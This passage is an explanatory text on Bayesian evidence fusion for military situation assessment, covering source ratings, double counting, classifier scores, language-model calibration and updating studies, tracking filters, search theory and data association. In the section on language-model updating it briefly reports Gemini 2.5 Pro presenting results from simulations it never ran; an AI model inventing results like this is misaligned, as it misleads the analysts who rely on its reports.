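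A missing report has a likelihood ratio too, which depends on whether the source was in a position to report. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a vehicle is on a road, and that a sensor watching the road would detect it 90 per cent of the time and give a false alarm 2 per cent of the time. If the sensor was certainly watching and reported nothing, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.98 and the probability of a vehicle falls to 9 per cent. If there was an even chance that it was watching, the probability falls only to 36 per cent.

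### The NATO ratings

Military organisations often rate a report with a letter for the source and a number for the information. *JDP 2-00*, the UK Ministry of Defence's intelligence doctrine of August 2023, calls this the NATO Intelligence Grading System and notes its older name, the Admiralty Code. Evaluators are supposed to judge the two separately, so improbable information from a usually reliable source is rated B5. A rating of F6 means that there is not enough evidence to judge either the source or the information, not that the report is worthless.

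The ratings are words, so they must be converted to numbers before they can be used in a calculation. In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) asked 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course to estimate the probability that a reported event would happen, given a single rating. The table shows their average estimates.

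| Source | Average probability | Information | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 86% | 1: confirmed by other sources | 93% |
| B: usually reliable | 73% | 2: probably true | 79% |
| C: fairly reliable | 57% | 3: possibly true | 61% |
| D: not usually reliable | 36% | 4: doubtful | 38% |
| E: unreliable | 18% | 5: improbable | 21% |

The averages fall in the right order, but the captains disagreed widely. Their answers for a D source ranged from 15 to 70 per cent. If the prior odds are even, 15 per cent corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 0.18, which counts against the event, and 70 per cent to a ratio of about 2.3, which counts in its favour. Each captain gave fairly consistent answers when repeating the test two weeks later, so most of the spread comes from differences between captains.

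The two scales also proved hard to separate. Only ten of the 37 captains treated them as independent, as the Army's field manual required. The others expected a reliable source to come with a high rating for its information. When one report had the better-rated source and the other had the better-rated information, the captains favoured the one with the better-rated information in 72 per cent of comparisons in one session and 78 per cent in the other. Samet also describes an Army field exercise in which 87 per cent of the ratings paired matching levels of the two scales (A1, B2, C3 and so on). B2 alone made up 74 per cent, so the ratings did little to distinguish one report from another.

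Samet's sample was small, and the captains judged ratings without seeing the text of a report. The text might have narrowed their disagreement, but evaluators in the field exercise had full reports and still relied heavily on one of the two ratings. Samet suggested replacing the two ratings with a single number for the probability that the report is true, and 21 of the captains favoured a single scale.

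A single probability would remove the ambiguity of the words, but that alone would not make it safe to use in Bayes' rule. Samet explains that the number rating expresses how likely the reported fact is after the evaluator has considered everything else known about it. The rating is therefore a posterior, and an analyst who treats it as the weight of one report will count the other information twice. The label "confirmed by other sources" makes this mistake easy. It is safer to record how probable the report would be under each hypothesis and to list the confirming reports separately.

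### Reports that share a source

Suppose the prior odds on a hypothesis are 1 to 10 and two reports arrive, each with a likelihood ratio of 5 when taken alone. If the reports are independent, the odds become 25 to 10, a probability of 71 per cent. If the second is a copy of the first, its likelihood ratio is 1, because it would have arrived whether or not the hypothesis was true. The odds are then 5 to 10, a probability of 33 per cent.

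When several assessments copy material from one source, the repetition can look like new corroboration. *JDP 2-00* calls this circular reporting. The 1979 training tape had a similar effect. Several command centres agreed because the network had sent them the same attack data, so their agreement did not corroborate the attack.

Many cases lie between independence and copying. Two patrols may see the same vehicle from different hills but through the same haze. The correct ratio for the second report compares its probability under each hypothesis *given the first report*. Here that ratio is between 1 and 5. If it were 2, the final probability would be 50 per cent.

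*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how quickly the value of related reports declines. In its artificial problem, two sources each give three yes-or-no reports about a hidden fact, and every report is right 65 per cent of the time. The correlation between the correctness of reports from the same source varies from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (copies). The second column below shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth. The third shows the probability those three reports would justify, starting from even odds. The last three columns show the error of simple rules applied to all six reports, measured as the average squared distance from the exact probability.

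| Correlation | Worth of three agreeing reports | Probability from even odds | Error: count every report | Error: count each source's first report | Error: count each source's majority once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% | 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% | 0.0092 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% | 0.0209 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% | 0.0296 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping only the first report from each source avoids double counting but discards information. At a correlation of 0.3, it does worse than counting every report. Taking the majority of each source's reports and counting that once does better than keeping the first report at every correlation below 1. The majority method looks like a sensible default, at least in problems like this one, when an analyst knows that reports share a source but not how strongly they are correlated.

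### Classifier scores

A machine-learned classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort images or signals into classes. Suppose one trained on equal numbers of warships and merchant ships gives a contact a score of 0.9 for "warship". If the classifier is well calibrated, 0.9 is a posterior probability, but it has the training set's prior of 50 per cent built in. Dividing out that prior recovers the likelihood ratio:

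**likelihood ratio = odds from the score ÷ odds in the training set**

Dividing the score's odds of 9 to 1 by the training set's odds of 1 to 1 gives a likelihood ratio of 9. Where only 1 per cent of ships are warships, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8 per cent. If warships had made up only 10 per cent of the training set, the same score would imply a likelihood ratio of 81 and a posterior probability of 45 per cent. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of examples in the training set.

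This correction works when the proportion of warships changes, but only if each type of ship still looks to the sensor as it did in training. Suppose that scores near 0.9 were nine times as common among warships as among merchant ships in training, but haze triples how often merchant ships receive them. Such scores are now only three times as common among warships as among merchant ships, and at a 1 per cent base rate the probability of a warship falls to about 3 per cent, although the classifier still displays 0.9. New camouflage or a different camera can have the same effect. A classifier with only two classes must also put an unfamiliar vessel, such as a research ship, into one of them.

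Engineers can correct a classifier's scores by adjusting them to match its success rate on examples kept out of training. If those examples come from the old conditions, the adjustment may not fit the new area. They can fix this by labeling some contacts from the new area and measuring how often each class receives each score.

Repeated scores, like repeated reports, may not be independent evidence. Thirty video frames of one ship in the same patch of haze are much closer to one report than to thirty. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs may also make the same mistakes.

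### How confident language models are, and how often they are right

A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to generate more, can read a report, choose an explanation and give a percentage for how likely that explanation is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that this percentage is only more generated text, because models learn how people express confidence but not how often confident people are right. Experiments from 2026 suggest that this claim is too broad, since some models' percentages are informative on some tasks, but the experiments don't support treating a model's percentage as the actual probability.

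*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six laboratories to answer questions and give their confidence from 0 to 100. The stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 98 per cent, but it was right about 82 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the "clean" condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

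The gap between the stated 98 per cent and the measured 82 per cent makes a large difference in a calculation. Suppose a model with GPT-5.6 Sol's record answers a yes-or-no question for which both answers are equally likely beforehand, and that it errs equally often in each direction. The stated figure gives a likelihood ratio of 49, while the measured rate gives about 4.6. With prior odds of 1 to 10, the stated figure leads to a posterior of 83 per cent and the measured one to 31 per cent. The measured rate comes from one set of questions, so an analyst would need to measure it again on military reports.

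*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions with a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a calibrated-random baseline. Two models did better than the human tester, though a single tester is a weak standard. More reasoning and larger models generally helped.

A model's stated confidence may be useless on some tasks. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could identify an author by age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher for wrong answers. Some models consistently stated higher confidence than others, so a high figure was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was correct. The task was unusual, but attributing an anonymous message to an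 author is a recognisable intelligence problem. In such a case, the analyst should ignore the stated confidence and use the model's measured success rate.

### Whether language models update correctly

A language model whose estimates of its own accuracy are wrong may still be able to apply Bayes' rule to numbers it is given. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested five families of models pretrained on text but not further trained as assistants. The larger and more capable models updated their beliefs more consistently with the rule.

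In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared language models' answers with exact ones. They invented a science of proteins so that no model could rely on memory, and gave each model eight possible classes, a prior, six experiments and the probabilities of every result. The model chose experiments and revised its beliefs after each one. Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models soon departed from the correct posterior, and by the end they gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian program did. With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer, and Google's Gemma 4 31B performed as well as the Bayesian program.

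A harder version had no exact formula and required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one, but when it could not run code, it reported results from simulations it had never run. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the Bayesian program. A headquarters can guard against invented results by having the model call a program for the calculation and keeping the program's output where an analyst can check it.

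Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models' probabilities for related events were consistent enough to avoid the sure-loss bets that Ramsey described. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, over half of the sets of answers were inconsistent for nearly every model and type of test. When they asked the related questions in one conversation, the figure fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma. A fresh conversation may produce a different prior, so a situation model should store the current probabilities and give them to the language model each time.

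Models can also give their own prior too little weight. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* measured how nine models combined their initial answers to arithmetic problems with a suggested answer. Bayes' rule gives the prior a weight of 1, but the models gave it between 0.20 and 0.65. If a model gave a base rate a weight of 0.5, prior odds of 1 to 99 would act like odds of about 1 to 10, and the classifier score of 0.9 would give a probability of 47 per cent instead of 8. These results don't show whether models also underweight base rates that a user states, and the protein experiment suggests that reasoning models can avoid doing so.

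Shao and colleagues used their artificial problem to test whether models handle reports that share a source. They told four models the prior, the reliability of the reports, which reports shared a source and how strongly those were correlated. The models answered 2,976 versions of the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both using a little reasoning, weighted the reports almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna ran without reasoning. Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight and treated three exact copies as worth nearly three independent reports. Luna stayed too close to the prior.

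The researchers then added an instruction to count only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed it in all 744 cases, and their average squared error rose by 0.044, equivalent to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. Haiku also did worse when the reports were independent, but it did better when they were copies. Luna followed the instruction in only 165 of the 744 independent cases and still improved slightly. The same instruction can therefore help one model and harm another, so users have to test it on the model they plan to use. Merely grouping the reports under source headings made little difference on average.

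These results are good evidence that current models can do the arithmetic when someone supplies the likelihoods and the links between reports. In a real headquarters, supplying those inputs is the hard part. The links to record include those between a model's own output and the reports it used. If a model reads three intercepts and writes an assessment, entering that assessment as a fourth report counts the intercepts twice, unless the model contributed knowledge the analysts did not already have.

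## Following what moves and what goes unseen

A report describes a ship or vehicle at the moment of observation, and the ship or vehicle may move before the next report arrives. A situation model therefore keeps a track, a running estimate of one entity's position and movement, and must carry it forward between reports. The standard method is a Bayesian filter, which repeatedly predicts where the entity may have gone and then corrects the prediction with the next report.

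### Predict, then correct

The filter works on the entity's state, which usually means its position and velocity. Let p₀(a) be the probability, after the last report, that the entity was in state a. Let q(b | a) be the probability that an entity in state a will be in state b when the next report, y, arrives. L(y | b) is the likelihood of that report if the entity is in state b. Then:

**Predict:** r(b) = the sum, over every state a, of q(b | a) × p₀(a)

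**Correct:** p₁(b) = L(y | b) × r(b) ÷ C

The first line adds up all the ways of reaching state b, each weighted by the probability of its starting state. The second applies Bayes' rule with the prediction as the prior. C is the total of L(y | b) × r(b) over all states, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. They then become p₀ for the next cycle.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ship is in the western half of a strait with probability 0.9 and in the eastern half with probability 0.1. Over the next hour, a ship in the west has a 0.3 probability of crossing to the east, and a ship in the east stays there. The predicted probabilities are therefore 0.63 for the west and 0.37 for the east. A radar then reports an echo in the east, which it would do with probability 0.6 if the ship were there and 0.1 if it were not. Multiplying each predicted probability by the probability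 of the echo gives 0.063 for the west and 0.222 for the east, so the ship is in the east with probability 0.222 ÷ 0.285, or about 0.78. Without the prediction step, the same echo would give the east a probability of only 0.4.

*Early maritime applications of particle filtering* (Richardson, Stone and colleagues, 2003) sets out the two assumptions the recursion needs. Where the entity goes next must depend only on its present state, and each report must depend only on the state at the time of the report. A designer can often satisfy both by enlarging the state. For example, a speed reading depends on more than position, so the state has to include velocity. It is harder when a sonar detects nothing for several hours, because that result may depend on the whole path a submarine took during that time.

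### The Kalman filter

A Kalman filter is the Bayesian filter for the case where all the uncertainties follow bell curves. It needs only an average and a variance for each quantity. The variance is the average squared error, and its square root is a typical error.

Suppose a ship is moving along a channel. The filter predicts that it is 10 km from the entrance, with a variance of 4 (a typical error of 2 km). A radar measures 13 km, with a variance of 1. The filter weights the measurement by the prediction's share of the total variance:

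Weight on the measurement = 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8

New estimate = 10 + 0.8 × (13 − 10) = 12.4 km

New variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

The estimate is closer to the radar's figure because the radar is more precise. The new variance is smaller than that of either the prediction or the measurement, because each contributes information.

Between reports the variance grows. Suppose that small, unpredictable changes in the ship's movement add 0.16 to the variance every minute.

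| Minutes since the last report | Variance | Typical error | Weight on the next measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 km | 0.44 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 2.0 km | 0.80 |
| 60 | 10.4 | 3.2 km | 0.91 |
| 180 | 29.6 | 5.4 km | 0.97 |

With a radar report every 20 minutes, the variance would keep swinging between 0.8 and 4. If reports stop, the filter gives its old estimate less and less weight, and the next measurement almost replaces it. These figures assume that the filter uses the correct average speed for the ship. If its speed estimate had a typical error of 6 km/h, that alone would cause a position error of about 6 km after one hour and 18 km after three. A map that leaves the ship's symbol at its last reported position hides this growing uncertainty.

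The Kalman filter's variance does not depend on the measured value. A radar reading of 30 km would also leave a variance of 0.8, with a new estimate of 26 km. But the typical gap between prediction and measurement is only about 2.2 km here, so a gap of 20 km suggests that the radar has picked up a different ship or that the filter's model of how this one moves is wrong. The filter's update does not detect either problem, so designers add a check on the size of the gap.

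### Several possibilities at once

A Kalman filter is exact only if movement and measurements are linear (weighted sums of the parts of the state, with fixed weights) and all errors follow bell curves. The filter often works well for an aircraft that a radar observes every few seconds, but it works badly when the evidence supports several separate locations for the target.

Suppose a fishing boat with a dead engine drifts towards an island, and the current may carry it round either side. There is a 60 per cent chance that it is now 10 km north of the island's centre and a 40 per cent chance that it is 10 km south. The average position is 2 km north of the centre, so a single bell curve would peak on dry land, where the boat cannot be.

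With only two routes, an engineer could run a Kalman filter for each and weight them. Sonar can produce shapes that are much harder to describe this way. Richardson and colleagues describe a listening device that hears submarines well at about 30 and 60 nautical miles but poorly in between. If it picks up a sound from one direction, the submarine is probably in one of several patches where that direction crosses the rings at those two distances. If it hears nothing, the submarine is more likely to be between or outside the rings.

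A particle filter can represent any of these shapes. It simulates many possible paths, called particles, and gives each a weight. When a report arrives, the program moves every particle forward, adding random variation for the unpredictable part of the entity's movement. It multiplies each particle's weight by the likelihood of the report at that particle's position, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The probability that the boat is north of the island is the total weight of the particles there.

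After several reports, a few particles may hold almost all the weight, leaving too few to describe the likely areas in detail. The program then resamples, copying heavy particles and deleting light ones. In the method Richardson and colleagues used, a particle with 2.3 times the average weight produces two copies and has a 30 per cent chance of producing a third. A particle with 0.3 times the average has a 30 per cent chance of being kept. The program then gives all the particles equal weight again.

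Their programs were running in the 1970s, before the name "particle filter" existed. The US Coast Guard's version stored a latitude, longitude and weight for each particle. The US Navy's submarine-tracking version added velocity, and a later one for the Mediterranean added the route the submarine was following. The method's main drawback is the amount of computation it requires. A Kalman filter for the ship in the channel stores two numbers, while a particle filter may need thousands of simulated ships to describe the same bell curve.

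### Evidence from finding nothing

In the fishing-boat example, call the water north of the island area A and the water south of it area B. An aircraft searches A. If the boat were there, the search would find it 80 per cent of the time, but the crew finds nothing. That outcome has a likelihood of 0.2 if the boat is in A and 1 if it is in B:

A: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

B: 0.4 × 1 = 0.40

Dividing each by the total of 0.52 gives 23 per cent for A and 77 per cent for B. The probability of B has almost doubled even though nobody has looked there. In a particle filter, the program multiplies the weight of every particle in A by 0.2 and then rescales all the weights.

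The next flight should go to B. If it also has an 80 per cent chance of finding the boat if the boat is there, and it finds nothing, the probabilities return to 60 and 40 per cent, and A is again the better place to look. In practice the boat drifts between flights. If it had a 10 per cent chance of moving from either area to the other after the first search, the prediction step would raise the probability for A from 23 to 28 per cent before the second flight took off.

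The result depends heavily on the 80 per cent chance of success. If haze had cut that chance to 40 per cent, the probability that the boat was in A would still be 47 per cent after the first search. The calculation also assumes that the boat is in one of the two areas. A cautious planner would give some probability to the boat being somewhere else, and that probability would rise with each failed search.

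### The search for the *Scorpion*

The US Navy used this reasoning in 1968 to look for the nuclear submarine USS *Scorpion*, which sank in the Atlantic that May with 99 men aboard. Samuelson's *Search Theory* recounts the search from the recollections of Lawrence Stone, one of the mathematicians involved. John Craven, who led the analysis, and Frank Andrews, a retired submarine captain, described several ways in which the submarine might have been lost. Henry Richardson then had to turn these scenarios into a probability map of the seabed.

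*Operations analysis during the underwater search for Scorpions* (Richardson and Stone, 1971) describes nine scenarios, each weighted by its credibility. Random simulations of each scenario showed where the wreck might have come to rest, and the weighted results gave each cell of a search grid a prior probability. Stone spent seven weeks aboard the search ship *Mizar* near the Azores, working with mathematical tables, a slide rule and a small desktop calculator.

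During the search, the analysts repeatedly calculated the probability that the effort so far would have found the wreck if it were in a given cell. They used these figures to update the map and recommend where to look next. They also multiplied each figure by the cell's prior probability and added the results to get the overall chance that the search would have succeeded by then. In the fishing-boat example, that chance after the first flight is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent.

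The team found the wreck in October, within 260 yards (200 in Samuelson's article) of the cell with the highest prior probability. This was an impressive result for the original map, but it is weaker evidence for the value of updating, because that cell had been the favourite from the start. The search took months mainly because the sonar performed badly, the team had trouble navigating the sensor sled, and the one sensor that worked well was a short-range camera.

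One success also cannot show how the Navy would have fared without the map. Stone told Samuelson about a better comparison. For a time, patrol aircraft hunting submarines in the Pacific flew some searches that a computer had planned with these methods and others that staff had planned by hand. The computer-planned searches were about twice as likely to detect the submarine. Samuelson's article does not give the number of searches or explain how the Navy chose a method for each, so the computer may have planned the easier searches.

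Bernard Koopman, who founded search theory in the 1940s, objected to using subjective probabilities such as the scenario weights. Stone answered that the theory is hard to apply without them. The loss of a submarine is a one-time event, so analysts have no record of similar losses from which to calculate how often each scenario occurs. They can at least write the weights down and test how much the map changes when they alter them.

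### A search that missed

The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people aboard, shows what can go wrong with the detection probability. The aircraft's two flight recorders had beacons meant to send out sound under water, but two ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. Three other searches, one on the surface and two with sonar, also failed to locate the wreck.

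French investigators then asked Stone, Keller and colleagues for a probability map that took all four failed searches into account. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014) describes how the team built the map from 75,000 particles. Allowing for crash damage to the beacons, they estimated that ships passing close enough to the wreck would have detected a signal with probability 0.77. They therefore multiplied the weight of each particle near the ships' paths by 0.23. Because they still doubted the beacons, they also drew a second map that assumed neither had worked.

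In April 2011, after a week of searching, a new expedition found the wreck in an area the listening ships had covered thoroughly. The second map had given that location a high probability. When investigators connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, it produced no signal.

The silence was evidence about the beacons as well as the wreck. By the team's figures, there was a 16 per cent chance before the search that both beacons were dead. If the wreck was in the area the ships had covered, hearing nothing raised that chance to about 70 per cent. Stone and colleagues concluded that they should have calculated the probabilities of beacon failure and wreck location jointly, instead of drawing two separate maps. A commentator in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) pointed out that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled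 out the area the ships had already covered.

### Tests in StarCraft

Each search at sea yields at most one right answer, so it is a poor way to measure a method's error rate. Computer games provide many more right answers. In the strategy game StarCraft, players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies, but each sees only what is near their own units, and a "fog of war" hides the rest of the map. Recordings of finished games show where everything was, so researchers can give a program one player's view and compare its estimates with the truth.

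Weber, Mateas and Jhala (2011), in *A Particle Model for State Estimation in Real-Time Strategy Games*, tested a simplified particle filter that used one particle for each enemy unit that had gone out of sight, instead of the many a full particle filter would use. Each particle moved in a straight line, and its weight fell steadily to zero. In games between two of the factions, the best settings removed a flying unit's particle after about 6 seconds and a ground attacker's after about 22, but never removed a building's.

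The program estimated how many enemy units were in each region of the map. The researchers scored its estimates on a scale where 0 meant forgetting units as soon as they disappeared and 1 meant perfectly tracking every unit once seen. Leaving each unit at its last known position scored 0.669. The particle method scored 0.739, which closed about a fifth of the remaining gap to perfect tracking.

A StarCraft-playing program won 78 per cent of its games with the particle method and 67 per cent with last known positions. Each version played 36 games, so the difference was 28 wins against 24, which chance could easily produce. The program also won 67 per cent when it could see the entire map. Weber and colleagues suspected that this version did worse than expected because it had no need to send out scouts, which also distract the opponent.

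*Inferring Strategies from Limited Reconnaissance in Real-time Strategy Games*, by Hostetler, Dereszynski and colleagues, describes a fuller particle filter that treats the failure to see a type of unit as evidence. It measures scouting effort by how much of the enemy's two main building areas a player has seen. Not seeing a type of unit lowers its estimated number much more after a thorough look than after a glance. The model also allows for clustering, since a scout who sees one worker has probably seen most of them.

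On 509 recorded games, this filter estimated the numbers of two common fighting units better than averages from past games did, from the moment scouting began. The averages were better for workers, which nearly every player produces at the same rate. The filter omits resampling because, during long periods without observations, resampling could remove every particle representing an unusual strategy before a scout saw signs of it.

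*Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* (Synnaeve, Lin and colleagues, 2018) replaced hand-written movement rules with a neural network trained on about 59,000 human games. The network predicted which types of unit each square would contain, in a grid of at most 16 by 16 squares covering the map. The table compares its predictions of hidden units five seconds ahead with those of simpler methods. Precision is the share of predicted units that were present, recall is the share of present units that were predicted, and F1 combines the two.

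| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last known position, erased if a later look finds the place empty | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Remember every sighting and never erase | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| The same, plus units that the game's rules imply | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Neural network | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The network was much better than the alternatives, but more than half of the hidden units it predicted were not there. Keeping every sighting on the map finds more units than using last known positions, but it also fills the map with positions that units have left.

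Better estimates did not always lead to better play. Synnaeve and colleagues gave the forecasts to an existing StarCraft program and ran 1,820 games with each setting. When the program used five-second forecasts only to decide what to build, its win rate rose from 61 to 66 per cent, the same as when it received the true numbers. Using the five-second forecasts to position its army brought no improvement, and using 30-second forecasts cut its win rate to 50 per cent. The researchers noted that when an estimate keeps changing, an army can advance, retreat and take losses for nothing. Even the true positions of hidden units lowered the win rate to 57 per cent when the program used them only for tactics, perhaps because its developers had tuned its rules for ordinary vision.

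A recent system for StarCraft II, the game's successor, shows how much depends on memory. In *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, StarWM, to predict what a player would see five seconds later. They scored its predictions by how far predicted units were from the real ones, with a penalty for missing or invented units. For the player's own side, StarWM's error was 3.46, against 8.37 for copying the current view. For the enemy's visible units, its error was 18.09, slightly worse than 16.13 for copying.

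StarWM made its forecasts from a single view, without the running estimate that a Bayesian filter carries forward. Adding two earlier views slightly improved its forecasts of the enemy side, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that it needed stronger memory and a model of what the player should believe about unseen things. Even so, against the strongest opponent tested, a player program based on a larger language model won 10 of 20 games with StarWM's forecasts and 4 of 20 without them.

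### What games leave out

AI programs can now beat the best human players at some games with hidden information. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports that one of them, Ataraxos, won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against the most decorated human player of the board wargame Stratego. But both Stratego players start with the same set of pieces, so each knows which pieces the other has, but not where each one is. In the online game Generals.io, where another program has reached superhuman level, a public scoreboard shows each player's total army and territory. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how players can use those totals to work out what an opponent is doing out of sight, but no real opponent publishes such a scoreboard.

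StarCraft hides more, but when a unit comes into view, the game still reports its type and position without error or delay. Real sensors have both problems and also produce false alarms, so a military filter needs likelihoods for echoes from birds and waves as well as for ships. Every unit on a StarCraft map also belongs to a known list of types with fixed speeds, and there is no civilian traffic to mistake for an enemy.

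The learned models were also trained on thousands of finished games, all played under the same rules and with the hidden positions revealed afterwards. Military analysts have few comparable records, and may never learn where an opponent's units were. A method's advantage in one game also may not carry over to different conditions. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2026) found that, in a small game of collecting food under fog, predicting an unseen opponent's destination stopped helping when food was plentiful or when the opponent was simply chasing the player.

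## Deciding which reports concern the same thing, and how many things there are

A filter can correct a track only if we know which entity a new report came from, and often that is the main uncertainty. In Laskey and Mahoney's example, an analyst has three reports (an old radar intercept, an image of an unidentified unit and a new intercept) and must decide where the new intercept came from. Data association is the engineering term for deciding which reports come from the same entity.

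The analyst can treat the possible origins of the new report as hypotheses and apply Bayes' rule. The priors and likelihoods here are invented.

| Origin of the new report | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unit in the image | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 79% |
| The battery from the old intercept, which has moved | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 5% |
| A battery nobody has observed before | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 16% |

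The products add up to 0.38, and dividing each by that total gives the posteriors. The hypotheses must not overlap, so the calculation assumes that the old intercept and the image came from two different units. The first two hypotheses then each imply two units and the last implies three, so the probability of a third unit is 16 per cent. A fuller table would include a row for a false alarm.

The analyst's background knowledge affects the priors. Laskey and Mahoney explain that batteries in one regiment are usually far enough apart to cover a wide area, with some overlap. A new battery right beside a known one would therefore get a lower prior. They also note that the number of actors varies between situations, so a program must be able to create new entities as well as match reports to existing ones.

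### How the possibilities multiply

Suppose a radar sweep produces three reports and the model already has three tracks. Most methods assume that each track produces at most one report per sweep and that each report comes from at most one track. An unmatched report is then a false alarm or a new entity, and an unmatched track is a missed detection. There are 34 possible assignments: 1 that matches nothing, 9 that match one pair, 18 that match two pairs and 6 that match all three. With ten reports and ten tracks, there are 234,662,231 possible assignments.

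Those figures are for a single sweep. Over ten sweeps, three tracks and three reports per sweep allow 34¹⁰ histories, or about two quadrillion, even if no new entity appears.

Programs reduce these numbers by drawing a gate, a region around each track's predicted position. For each track, they consider only the reports inside its gate. In the earlier example of a ship in a channel, the typical gap between prediction and radar reading was about 2.2 km (a variance of 5). A gate extending three times that distance, 6.7 km either way, would exclude a correct report only about 3 times in 1,000 if the errors follow a bell curve. If each report falls inside a different track's gate and no other, the 34 assignments shrink to 8 and the 234 million to 1,024. In that case, the program can also decide each pair separately.

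Gates fail when an entity moves in a way the filter did not predict. If a ship turns sharply, its next report may fall outside its gate, and the program will then record a missed detection for that ship and start a track for a new one. A wider gate makes this less likely but lets in more false alarms. Gates also don't help much when entities are close together, because their gates overlap and a report can fall inside more than one.

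### Choosing the nearest report

The simplest way to settle the remaining cases is to give each track the report closest to its prediction. A nearest neighbor filter then uses that report "as if it were the true one" (Li and Bar-Shalom, 1996, *Tracking in Clutter With Nearest Neighbor Filters*).

Suppose the filter predicts ship A at 10 km along the channel and ship B at 12 km, and the radar reports echoes at 11.5 and 14 km. The echo at 11.5 km is the nearest to both ships. Global nearest neighbour avoids giving it to both by choosing the pairing with the lowest total cost. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds this pairing. With squared distance as the cost, the two complete pairings compare as follows:

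A to 11.5 and B to 14: 1.5² + 2² = 6.25

A to 14 and B to 11.5: 4² + 0.5² = 16.25

The program picks the first pairing. This is fast, and it works well when entities are far apart and false alarms are rare. But the first pairing may be wrong. If both echoes come from these two ships and the errors follow bell curves with a variance of 5, it is e^((16.25 − 6.25) ÷ 10), or about 2.7, times as likely as the second, which makes it 73 per cent likely. The program nevertheless updates both tracks as if it were certain. After a wrong choice, the next predictions start from the wrong places, which makes another wrong choice more likely.

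### Averaging over the assignments

*Tracking in a Cluttered Environment With Probabilistic Data Association* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1975) proposed using every plausible report, weighted by the probability that it came from the tracked object. Joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) extends this to several tracks. It calculates the probability of each joint assignment, adds these up to find the probability that each report belongs to each track, and moves the track to the weighted average. *The probabilistic data association filter* (Bar-Shalom, Daum and Huang, 2009) calls averaging a soft decision and choosing the single best hypothesis a hard one.

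For ship A, the average report is 0.73 × 11.5 + 0.27 × 14, or about 12.17 km. Applying the earlier Kalman weight of 0.8 moves A from 10 to 11.74 km. JPDA also gives A's position a variance of about 1.6, compared with 0.8 under nearest neighbour, because it includes the disagreement between the two pairings. The larger variance better reflects the uncertainty and keeps the gate wide enough to recover from a mistake. *Influence Diagrams for Robust Multi-Target Tracking* (2025) describes the method as robust to ambiguous reports and computationally efficient in moderate clutter.

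Its weakness appears when the same calculation is done for both ships.

| | Ship A or lower ship (km) | Ship B or upper ship (km) | Distance apart (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 10.00 | 12.00 | 2.00 |
| Radar reports | 11.50 | 14.00 | 2.50 |
| Nearest neighbour | 11.20 | 13.60 | 2.40 |
| JPDA | 11.74 | 13.06 | 1.32 |
| Averaging after relabelling | 11.31 | 13.49 | 2.18 |

The echoes are further apart than the predictions, but JPDA moves the ships' estimated positions closer together because it bases each one partly on the other ship's echo. If this continues for several sweeps, the two tracks can merge, a fault that engineers call coalescence.

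The last row shows one remedy. Both pairings imply one ship at a little over 11 km and another at a little over 13 km, and they differ only in which is A. A program can therefore average the lower ship's positions across the pairings, and do the same for the upper ship, instead of averaging A's positions and B's. García-Fernández and Xia (2026), in *Variational PMB filter via coordinate descent Kullback-Leibler divergence minimisation*, derive a general version, which relabels the entities within each hypothesis so that the average loses as little information as possible. The position estimates improve, but the tracks no longer identify which ship is A and which is B. If A is a warship and B a merchant ship, the model needs to record separately the 73 per cent probability that the lower ship is A.

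### Postponing the choice

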